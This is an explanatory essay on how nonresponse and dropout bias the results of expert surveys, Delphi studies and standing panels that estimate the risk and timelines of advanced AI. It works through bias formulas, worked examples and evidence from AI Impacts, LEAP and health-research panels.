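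Answers are missing not at random if the chance of answering depends on Y even among experts with the same X. In the early 2010s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in a survey on the arrival of high-level machine intelligence because he considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports the survey, calls his response characteristic. To find out whether sceptics were staying away, the organisers pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Only three did, and all three expected such machines earlier than their group's mean. This is the opposite of what Dreyfus's refusal would suggest, but three people are far too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to answer.

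Survey organisers often compare respondents and non-respondents on traits they can look up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and found only small differences in citation count, seniority, gender and country of origin. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. These checks help rule out a large bias from the traits they cover, but they can't rule out a bias from opinions about AI, which nobody had recorded for the non-respondents.

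Hiding a survey's subject helps a little. The invitation to the 2017 survey didn't mention its content, so people couldn't easily turn it down because of their views on AI. But anyone who opened the survey and disliked the questions could still quit.

The reasons people give for leaving are also hard to interpret. Nine people dropped out in the second round of the Delphi study on artistic giftedness in *Beyond the canvas*. Five said they lacked time, three gave personal reasons and one had lost interest. Even a lack of time may reflect a person's opinions, because a researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is a silly idea will probably find it harder to spare an hour for the subject than one who is frightened of it.

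Answers can be missing at random even when people leave because of their opinions. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials, warns that participants may be more likely to drop out of a Delphi study if the feedback puts them in a minority. The organisers have those participants' first-round answers, and if these fully explain who leaves, the second-round answers are missing at random. But if someone changes their mind between rounds and leaves because of the new opinion, the organisers have no record of that opinion.

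### The error in a mean

Let u be the share of invited experts who are missing, A the mean of the answers that arrived, and B the mean the missing experts would have given. The mean for everyone is

M = (1 − u)A + uB

and the error in the reported mean is therefore

A − M = u(A − B)

When the combined estimate is a simple average, the error from missing experts equals the share of experts who are missing times the difference between the average estimate of those present and that of those missing. If the two groups have the same average, the error is zero however many experts are missing.

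*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers with a 15% response rate. The mean answer to a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 16.2%. Only 1,321 of the respondents answered that question, but assume they were typical of all respondents. Suppose the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 8%. The true mean would then be 9.2%, and the survey's mean would be too high by 0.85 × (16.2 − 8), or about 7 percentage points. If they would have averaged 24%, the true mean would be 22.8%.

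Both suppositions are invented. The survey's organisers looked for signs of response bias on some questions and found none that would affect the results much. Without such evidence, the true mean could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every researcher who didn't respond would have said 0%, to 87.4%, if they all would have said 100%.

The median has no equally simple formula, but its limits are easy to work out. If 20% of the experts are missing, the full group's median has to lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers that arrived. If more than half are missing, the median could be anywhere.

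### Why a large sample doesn't help

The formula for the error doesn't include the number of people who answered. If the organisers doubled their mailing list and again heard from 15%, with the same difference between respondents and non-respondents, the mean would still be 7 points too high, but it would look more reliable because it would be based on twice as many answers.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the same error in a form that separates its causes. Let G be the probability each invited expert would give, R whether they answer (1 or 0), and f the response rate, which is 1 − u. The mean of the answers that arrived is the average of R × G over everyone invited, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the average of G leaves

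A − M = Cov(R, G)/f

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). So

A − M = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between answering and the probability an expert would give, and σ is the standard deviation of those probabilities. At a response rate of 15%, the square root is 2.38. If σ is 20 percentage points, which is about what it is on the seven-expert panel, a correlation of only 0.05 makes the mean 2.4 points too high.

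Meng also works out how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate mean. The number is at most

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

If the correlation between whether people respond and what they answer is 0.05, and half the population responds, the survey is as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, even if that half is 115 million American voters. With a 15% response rate, the equivalent random sample is about 71, so thousands of survey answers could be no more accurate than a random sample of 71 researchers.

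Nobody can estimate ρ from the answers alone, because the data include only people who answered. Pollsters can check a poll against the election result, but there is no record of what AI researchers who didn't respond believe. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. Both surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first dose, and the one with a median sample of 25,000 was less accurate than the one with a median sample of 2,700.

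*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that Meng's framework leaves out every source of survey error except biased sampling. Meng limits the formula to cases where analysts can trust the recorded answers. This is a serious restriction for AI risk, because the public's answers shifted a lot when the organisers of the 2022 tournament changed the question format. But these other errors add to the bias from missing people, and a larger sample wouldn't remove either.

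In a small panel, ρ can be large by chance even if people are missing completely at random. Its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of people invited, which gives 0.007 for a mailing list of 20,000 and 0.41 for a panel of seven. A workshop that loses one of its seven members to a cancelled flight can therefore end up with a very different mean, even though the cancellation had nothing to do with anyone's views on AI.

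### Removing one expert at a time

The table shows what happens to the seven-expert panel when each member in turn is missing.

| Missing answer | Mean | Median | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 16.9% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.5% | 16.9% | 7.5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 3% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 12.8% | 3% | 2.7% |
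| 60% | 6.9% | 3% | 2.1% |

On this panel, the mean changes most when the highest answer is removed. Removing an expert who said x from a panel of n with mean m changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), and the highest answer, 60%, is much further from m than any other. Removing the most worried expert lowers the mean by 7.6 percentage points, while removing the most sceptical one raises it by 2.4.

The effect on the median depends on which side of it the missing expert was on, so losing the 10% answer has the same effect as losing the 60% answer. The jumps are large here because the middle answers are far apart. In a panel of several hundred, losing one person would hardly move the median, but losing many people from the same side would move it.

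The logarithmic pool is about equally sensitive to losing the highest or the lowest estimate. The expert who said 60% gave odds 38 times the pooled odds, and the expert who said 0.1% gave odds 39 times smaller than the pooled odds, so losing either one changes the pooled odds by a factor of about 1.8. The effect of losing the lowest estimate grows without limit as that estimate approaches zero. If the most sceptical expert had said one in a billion, the pool would be 0.5% with that answer and 6.8% without it.

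Dropping the highest and lowest answers gives only limited protection against a missing expert. The full panel's trimmed mean is 8.3%. Without the expert who answered 60%, the organisers drop the 25% answer instead, and the trimmed mean falls to 4.1%. With Cooke's performance weights, losing an expert whose weight is zero leaves the estimate unchanged, but if one expert has all the weight and is missing, the estimate has to come from experts who previously had none.

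In a large study, one absence matters much less. If all 272 experts in the 2025 Delphi study contributed to its 21.5% mean for dangerous AI capabilities, losing one person who said 60% would lower the mean by 0.14 percentage points. Losing 27 people who averaged 60% would lower it to 17.3%. For organisers who report means, the largest risk is therefore that many of the most worried experts are absent for the same reason.

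### Revision and composition

When organisers question a panel twice, and some experts leave but nobody joins, the change in the combined estimate is the sum of two parts:

revision = the stayers' second estimate − the stayers' first estimate

composition effect = the stayers' first estimate − everyone's first estimate

Each "estimate" here is a combined one, so the split works for any pooling rule. For a mean, the bias formula gives the composition effect, with the leavers as the missing experts. If new people join, the composition effect also includes the difference between everyone's second estimate and the stayers' second estimate.

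Suppose the expert who estimated 60% leaves after the first round, and the other six all raise their estimates, from 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% to 1%, 1%, 3%, 8%, 15% and 30%.

| Rule | All seven, first round | The six stayers, first round | The six stayers, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.5% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |

The mean falls by 4.8 points, so the panel seems less worried even though every remaining member raised their estimate. Those revisions added 2.7 points, while the expert's absence (the composition effect) subtracted 7.6. If the median or the logarithmic pool is used instead, the combined estimate rises.

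Economists have found this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) gives the example of four forecasters, two who expect 4% inflation and two who expect 2%. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average rises from 3% to 3.3% if one of the 2% forecasters skips the next survey, and falls to 2.7% if one of the 4% forecasters skips it instead.

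In early 2008, the survey's organisers announced that forecasters had cut their prediction for growth in the current quarter from 2.2% to 0.7%. The earlier survey had 48 participants and the later one had 50, but only 42 people took part in both. Some of the drop could have come from six optimists leaving and eight pessimists arriving, but readers couldn't check this from the announcement. Forecasters who expected higher inflation than their colleagues tended to do so again a year later, so the combined forecast depends on which of them are missing. The organisers once considered tracking only people who had answered every survey from early 1999 to mid-2004, but found none.

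Averages from a changing panel would be comparable if the organisers recruited members at random from a stable population and members missed surveys for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. Engelberg and colleagues found no evidence for either assumption.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth wave of its standing panel repeated, for the first time, a question from the first wave in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Any difference between the two medians could arise because panelists changed their answers, because different people responded, or both. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem in their main analysis by using only the 89 people who had answered both times, so the rise in the mean from 50.5% to 56.9% came entirely from people changing their answers. This excluded 40 people who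 answered only before the talk and 24 who answered only after it.

The split doesn't fully isolate the effect of an absence. Suppose a Delphi study has three rounds, the 60% expert leaves after the first, and nobody else revises their answer in the second. The feedback before the third round would show a median of 3% instead of 5%, and some of the remaining experts might lower their answers in response. The calculation would count this as revision, although it happened only because the expert had left.

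### False consensus

False consensus is apparent agreement that arises because people who disagreed have left, not because anyone was persuaded. When the expert who answered 60% leaves the panel, the range of answers shrinks from 0.1–60% to 0.1–25%, and the standard deviation falls from 20.3 to 8.8 percentage points. *The COMET Handbook* suggests a fall in the standard deviation between rounds as one possible sign of growing consensus, but here it falls only because one expert left, and nobody changed their answer.

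The loss of a sceptic is harder to spot in percentage points. If the 0.1% expert leaves instead, the standard deviation rises slightly, to 21.0 points, because that expert's estimate was close to most of the others. On a scale of odds, however, that expert was one of the panel's two most extreme members. The standard deviation of the log odds corresponds to a factor of 10 for the full panel and a factor of 7 after either loss. Organisers who measure disagreement only in percentage points could therefore miss a false consensus among worried experts.

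*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* also warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. The worry is reasonable, but it describes only what may happen. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* also lists dissent as one way that people who leave may differ from those who stay, along with having less time and being less invested in the topic. It adds that studies seldom report clearly how their panels changed. If the people who left were busy but otherwise typical, their loss would not, on average, make a large panel look more united.

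An expert who copies the group's answer shifts the mean about as much as one who leaves. If the 60% expert stays but, to save time, enters the group's median of 5% in the second round, the mean drops to 6.7%, slightly lower than if they had left. The study would report a 100% response rate, and when the change in the mean is split between revision and composition, all of it would count as revision.

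## Who answers surveys and standing panels on AI risk

People often suspect that worried researchers answer surveys on AI risk more readily than unworried ones. If so, the published means are too high. The error equals the share of invited people who didn't answer, multiplied by the difference between the average estimates of those who answered and those who didn't. In the five surveys of AI researchers discussed here, that share was between 69% and 90%. The difference is much harder to measure, because it requires estimates from people who declined to give them.

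The organisers have therefore relied mostly on indirect checks. These checks make an extreme version of the suspicion implausible, but they could all miss a moderate bias.

### Five surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its latest results, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

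These researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% and a median of 10% that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. AI Impacts published the new results only in September 2026, so the most recent estimates in the series are almost two years old.

| Fieldwork | Source | Invited | Answered | What the organisers report about the missing |
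|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 549 | 170 (31%) | The organisers pressed 28 non-respondents; three answered, and all expected human-level machines sooner than their group's mean |
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | Non-respondents had more citations and longer careers, and more of them were women |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | Non-respondents had more citations, and fewer of them were PhD students or academics |
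| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | Company researchers, women, highly cited researchers and people in Asia answered less often |
| 2024 | Portfolio | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented |

These response rates are typical of surveys on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the invitations to their Delphi study, and 163 of those invitees (20%) completed the survey.

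The last row describes a problem with who gets invited. According to Portfolio, the organisers think frontier companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Some of the people closest to the most capable systems therefore never get an invitation.

### Going back to the people who didn't answer

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2012–13 survey, made the most direct attempt to test for bias. They went back to 28 non-respondents, who came from a conference on the philosophy of AI and a list of highly cited AI authors, and pressed them to answer. The original invitation had already urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise was futile.

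Müller and Bostrom got only three answers, and they compared the newcomers' forecasts of when human-level machines would arrive. They published no such comparison for how badly things might turn out, which is a separate question because someone can expect these machines soon and also expect them to be wonderful.

The original answers are more informative, because the survey went to four groups that responded at very different rates.

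| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |

(The question told respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist at some point, so these are conditional probabilities.)

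The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate. With only four groups, the rankings by worry and response rate would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. Another possible explanation is that people answer email from someone they have met. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the participants knew who was writing to them, while most of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors probably didn't. A comparison between groups also can't show whether the more worried members of any one group were the ones who answered.

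Uneven response rates raised the headline figure, a mean of 18% across all respondents. Participants in the general-intelligence conferences made up 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers. Weighting each group by the number of people invited gives a mean of about 12%, about a third lower. This is approximate because some people belonged to more than one group, and it assumes that the respondents in each group were typical of it.

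### Comparing traits instead of beliefs

The next three surveys compared respondents with people who hadn't answered, using public information such as where they worked and how often other researchers cited them.

Non-respondents to the 2016 survey had an average of 4,528 citations, compared with 2,740 for respondents, and had spent 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The organisers call the differences they found small, which is an understatement. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in their 2019 survey. A third of respondents were PhD students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents, and 80% worked in academia, compared with 68%.

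For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. According to the abstract of the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, most groups responded at similar rates, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for industry.

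So the typical respondent is more junior and more academic than the typical researcher on the mailing list. This seems to reflect how much spare time people have, or how much a reward matters to them, more than how worried they are. In 2023, the organisers offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes, an offer more attractive to a PhD student than to a senior researcher at a large company.

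These gaps don't seem to have moved the 2023 risk estimate much. Respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, so giving industry more weight would make little difference. Respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had graduated in North America and Europe. If people working in Asia hold views similar to those of the Asian graduates, their lower response rate made the estimate slightly too low.

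Skipped questions can undermine a check of this kind. Of the 524 people who answered the 2019 survey, 214 left out the forecasting questions. A technical error had also removed some questions from part of the sample, and the organisers had to send a corrected version. After a few more exclusions, 296 people remained in the main forecasting analysis, about 11% of those invited. The comparison of traits used all 524, so it can't show how the people who made forecasts differed from everyone else. Skipped questions were a minor problem in 2023, when on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

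### Why matching traits don't show matching beliefs

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 300 are worried about AI and would put the probability of catastrophe at 30% on average, while the other 700 would average 5%. The mean for the whole group is 12.5%. If 20% of the worried researchers answer a survey but only 10% of the rest do, the organisers receive 60 answers from the first group and 70 from the second, with a mean of 16.5%.

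If worry has nothing to do with gender, citations, employer or country, respondents and non-respondents will differ on these traits only by chance. The organisers could compare the two groups on every trait they can look up and find nothing wrong, even though the survey's mean is 4 percentage points too high. The invented survey has a response rate of 13% and a mean of 16.5%, both close to the real 2023 survey's 15% and 16.2%. The organisers could not tell from comparing traits whether they were in this situation.

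Checking a trait can reveal a bias in beliefs only if the trait predicts beliefs, and the traits these organisers checked mostly don't. In 2016, neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. In 2023, most traits had little connection with respondents' views on when such machines would arrive or how good their effects would be. An imbalance in one of these traits therefore does little harm, but a balance is also little evidence that the respondents' beliefs are representative.

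Weighting answers by a trait can fail to correct for missing experts even when the trait predicts beliefs. When organisers give extra weight to company researchers because few of them answered, they assume that those who answered hold similar views to those who didn't. But company researchers who make time for a survey on the future of AI may see its risks differently from colleagues who don't.

The 2023 survey came close to including a better test. Before the main mailing, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should have held similar views on average. If the people who answered only because of the money were less worried than those who would have answered anyway, the mean risk estimate among respondents should be lower in the paid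 group.

The pilot was too small for this comparison. Each group had about 1,000 addresses, so a 15% response rate would yield about 150 responses, and only about half of respondents saw the main extinction question. With roughly 70 answers per group and the same spread of opinion as in the full survey, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, as large as the bias in the invented example. The organisers then offered payment to the unpaid group as well, so only responses from the first few days can be compared. Splitting the whole mailing list in half and asking everyone the extinction question would have cut the standard error to about 1 percentage point, assuming response rates of 15% and 10%.

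### How much a keen minority could matter

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports how much some respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of those asked, 10.3% said "a great deal". The organisers conclude that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue can't have made up a large proportion of the sample.

Nobody knows the figure for non-respondents, which weakens this check. If only 2% of them had thought about the topic a great deal, such people would be about five times as common among respondents. The respondents' figure is still useful because it limits how much this particular group could have skewed the results.

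The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled shows how much a very worried, self-selected group can differ from a sample of researchers. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, and most of them may not have been AI experts. Before the talk, their mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. Self-selection can't explain the whole gap. Kestin and Soares list other possible reasons, including a change to the wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

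An extreme version of the suspicion about the 2023 survey is that the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject were all as worried as the Harvard audience, and that none of the non-respondents were like them. The other respondents would then have averaged 12.3%. If the non-respondents would also have averaged 12.3%, the true mean for everyone invited would be 12.9%, and the survey would have overstated it by 3.3 points.

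This group's real effect is probably smaller. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little or very little gave 5%. Both groups gave a median of 5% on another question in the same survey, about whether the long-run effect of human-level machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

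But this limit applies only to bias that works through previous interest. If a researcher who has never thought much about the subject answers because AI makes them uneasy, the question about past thinking won't detect that bias. The invented survey of 1,000 people would pass this test too.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is compatible with the suspicion that worried people are more likely to respond, because someone who believes AI will be extremely powerful may well be both optimistic about its progress and worried about the result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the general-intelligence conferences gave a mean probability of 28% to an "extremely good" outcome and 24% to an existential catastrophe,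 while the highly cited authors gave 20% and 8%.

If people answer these surveys because they believe AI will matter enormously, the results will overstate the chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. An organiser who checked only for too many pessimists could miss this bias, because the average respondent might still seem optimistic.

### New samples and repeat interviews

The same uncertainty affects estimates of change over time. An organiser can check whether opinion has changed by surveying a new sample from the same kind of population or by surveying the earlier respondents again.

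A survey that draws a fresh sample each time covers the field as it is now, including students who have just joined, and can't lose participants between rounds. But when its estimate changes, the cause may be that researchers changed their minds, that the population changed, or that different kinds of people chose to answer. Interviewing the same people again shows directly whether they changed their minds, but some drop out each round, and the panel gradually comes to represent an older generation of researchers.

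AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. Between 2022 and 2023 it widened its mailing list from two venues to six, which could have changed the results by itself. The organisers compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two venues with everyone else and found that their opinions were very similar. This check works well for a change in who was invited, but it can't account for a change in who accepted.

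The median estimate of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, in 2024, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. A median can jump like this with little change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers. It may be 5% when 49% of respondents say 10% or more, but it is at least 10% when 51% do. In 2023, the share who said at least 10% was between 41% and 51%, depending on the question's wording. In 2024 it was 51% for three wordings combined, according to Portfolio.

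A small change in who answers could be enough to raise the median to 10%, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 45% of the researchers on the mailing list would have said 10% or more in both years, and everyone was equally likely to answer in 2023. If the response rate then fell to 11.3% among these more worried researchers and to 8.9% among the rest, the overall response rate would be 10%, and 51% of the answers would be at or above 10%.

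There is no evidence that this happened. Researchers had good reasons to revise their views during 2024, and they also gave an earlier date, 2042 instead of 2047, for a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task. The smaller rise in the mean, from 16.2% to 18.3%, is still a better guide than the median to how much the answers changed.

Earlier rounds are evidence against a simple link between falling response rates and rising estimates. In 2016, 2019 and 2023, organisers asked how likely the long-run outcome was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if human-level machines existed. The medians were 5%, 2% and 5%, with response rates of 21%, 20% and 15%. If each fall in the response rate had left a more worried group of respondents, the medians should have risen steadily. But the definition of human-level machines changed for most respondents in 2019, and opinion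 in the field also changed, so a modest bias could easily go undetected in this comparison.

### The 49 people who answered twice

The 2019 survey combined both designs. Besides surveying a new sample, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the organisers could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those 49 were 3% of the 1,634 researchers invited in 2016.

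The two designs gave different pictures.

| Who answered | Date of a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Date of a 50% chance, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each year's main sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 people who answered both | 2062 | 2076 |

Fresh samples suggest that opinion hardly moved, while repeat interviews suggest that researchers pushed their forecasts back by 14 years. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the question. The 49 researchers interviewed again got the original definition, but the new sample in 2019 got an easier one, under which machines only had to match the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. The easier definition should have made the new sample's forecast earlier.

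Attrition also affected the panel's forecasts. In 2016, the 49 people who replied again in 2019 had expected high-level machine intelligence four years later than the full sample did. Where respondents had studied helps to explain the difference. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had studied for their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia had expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those educated in North America in 74. If the organisers had compared the 49 people's new date with the full sample's old one, they would have reported a shift of 18 years, four of which were due only to attrition.

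The remaining 14 years may be noise, because the change was not statistically significant and its direction depended on how the organisers asked the question. Among the 27 people who gave a year for each of several probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of success fell slightly, from 47 years to 40. Among the 22 who gave a probability for each of several dates, the median chance of success within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

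For risk, the closest comparison uses a score for the expected effect of these machines on humanity, from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). Across all responses, the average rose by 0.09 between 2016 and 2019. Among the 68 people who answered this question both times, it fell by 0.006. The margin of error for this smaller group is about 0.18 in either direction, so its average could have risen as much as the wider sample's or fallen noticeably. The comparison therefore can't show whether the field looked more optimistic only because different people had answered.

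Repeat interviews are the right way to find out whether people change their minds, but this group was too small to support much of a conclusion. A panel that keeps most of its members would be far more useful.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP is the main attempt to build a standing panel. It began with 339 experts, and 277 answered its second survey. That is a far better response than any of the one-off surveys achieved, but neither number includes people who declined to join the panel.

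In the ninth survey, from May to June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Those medians could shift if the panel lost members mainly from one side of the debate.

If the 277 people who answered the second survey were all among the original 339, 62 people (18%) were missing. The full panel's median then had to lie between the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers that arrived. That range is wider when the experts disagree more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes a LEAP question from 2025 on which they disagreed a great deal. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it no more than 30%. If the answers between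 those two points were evenly spread and 18% of the panel were missing, the full panel's median could be anywhere from about 44% to 67%. Those limits are the worst case, in which all the missing experts were on the same side. If their absence had nothing to do with their opinions, the effect would usually be small.

Absences build up over a series of surveys. Suppose that 82% of members answer each survey, and that missing one doesn't make a member more likely to miss another. About two-thirds of the panel would answer any given pair of surveys, but only 16%, or roughly 55 of the original 339 people, would answer all nine. In practice the same busy people probably miss several surveys, so the number who answer all nine should be higher. It still makes more sense to compare members across two surveys at a time than to follow only those who answered all nine, because they may be unusually committed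 to the subject.

To interpret a change on the question that LEAP repeated in its eighth survey, a reader therefore needs the two medians for the members who answered both times, and the number of those members. The reader also needs to know whether the organisers replace people who stop answering. If they do, newcomers' first answers get mixed with continuing members' revisions. Otherwise the panel gets smaller and is increasingly made up of the people who most enjoy forecasting AI.

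The institute also surveys members of the public and weights their answers. Weighting is easier for the public than for experts, because a census records how many people there are of each age and sex, while nobody has a list of everyone who counts as an AI expert.

One LEAP question depends on the panel's membership in a more unusual way. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked the experts what share of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each was closest to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's launch announcement, the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability that the scenario would happen. The institute corrected the wording after a critic writing as titotal objected.

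A forecast like this depends partly on who will still be on the panel. Suppose that in 2030, 100 of the original 339 experts think the rapid scenario fits best. If everyone votes, the answer is 29%. If 100 of the experts who disagree have lost interest and left, the answer is 42%. For most questions, missing experts can distort only the estimate, but here they would also change the outcome the institute uses to score it.

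## Experts who leave between rounds of a Delphi study or tournament

An expert who drops out of a Delphi study has usually given at least one estimate, unlike someone who never answers a survey. The organisers can therefore check whether the experts who left gave different first answers from those who stayed. Saeri and colleagues don't report this comparison for their Delphi study of AI risk, so the evidence on who leaves comes mostly from health research.

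### Whether dissenters leave more often

Boel and colleagues warn that people whose opinions are very different from the rest of the panel's may drop out of a Delphi study. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* reports a related test. The researchers invited 150 people to rate standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders at home, and 74 completed the main set of ratings in the first round. The researchers sent the revised standards to all 74, but only 38 completed the second round. The first-round ratings of these 38 did not differ significantly from those of the 36 who left.

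A panel that loses half its members is a good place to look for a difference, so finding no significant one is some evidence that disagreement wasn't the main reason for leaving. But the test could easily have missed a real difference, because the researchers corrected for making many comparisons by requiring p < 0.001. With groups of 38 and 36, the two averages had to be about 0.8 standard deviations apart to count as significant. If the true gap on some rating was half a standard deviation, the test had about a 10% chance of detecting it.

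Dissenters can also leave with almost no effect on an average. Suppose the seven-expert panel loses its two most extreme members, who said 0.1% and 60%. The logarithmic pool of the two leavers is 3.7% and that of the five stayers is 3.8%, so comparing the groups' averages on the odds scale would show almost no difference. The panel's median stays at 5%, but its mean falls from 14.5% to 8.3%. To find out whether dissenters leave, the organisers need to measure how far each expert's first answer was from the group's median, in either direction, and compare those distances between leavers and stayers.

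Some health researchers plan or run checks that come closer to this. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies* calculated each participant's average first-round score and plotted the averages of leavers and stayers separately for each type of participant. This is better than a single test across the whole panel, but someone who scores half the items very high and the other half very low will still land in the middle of the plot. The protocol for *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* proposes comparing the whole distribution of answers from people who withdrew with that of people who finished. It also proposes checking whether the final list would change if it were based only on people who answered the first round, only on those who answered the second, or only on those who answered both. An AI risk study could report its combined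 estimate in the same three ways with almost no extra work.

Leaving can also depend on what kind of expert someone is. For *Indicators for evaluating European population health*, researchers invited 51 experts and 30 stakeholders.

| | Invited | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Stakeholders | 30 | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| Both | 81 | 72 | 67 | 64 |

The panel lost 11% of its members between the first round and the last, but it lost 4% of the experts and 26% of the stakeholders. If the panel had been estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the experts averaged 5% and the stakeholders 20%, the mean would have been 10.6% for everyone invited, 9.8% in the first round and 9.0% in the third, without anyone changing their mind. This shift is modest, and the organisers could correct it by weighting the two groups.

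### Long questionnaires and large panels

Organisers have more control over the questionnaire than over their experts' opinions. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, examined 31 Delphi studies that chose outcomes for medical trials. The share of invited people who took part in the second round of voting ranged from 45% to 100% across the studies, and was about 80% or higher in 25 of them.

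They then used a regression to relate each panel's response rate to features of the study. There were 72 panels, because some studies had separate ones for different groups, such as patients and doctors. The response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower for every ten extra items on the questionnaire, and 0.8 points lower for every ten extra panel members. A questionnaire with 100 items would therefore have a response rate about 13 points lower than one with ten, with a margin of error from 3 to 23 points.

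These are associations, and the studies varied a lot around them. One with 148 items kept 86% of its panel, while one with nine items kept 52%. Studies with short questionnaires or small panels may also differ in other ways. *The COMET Handbook* mentions a Delphi study with fewer than ten participants that lost nobody, but its organisers had approached experts they already knew. Those relationships may be why nobody left, in which case inviting a small panel of strangers wouldn't get the same result.

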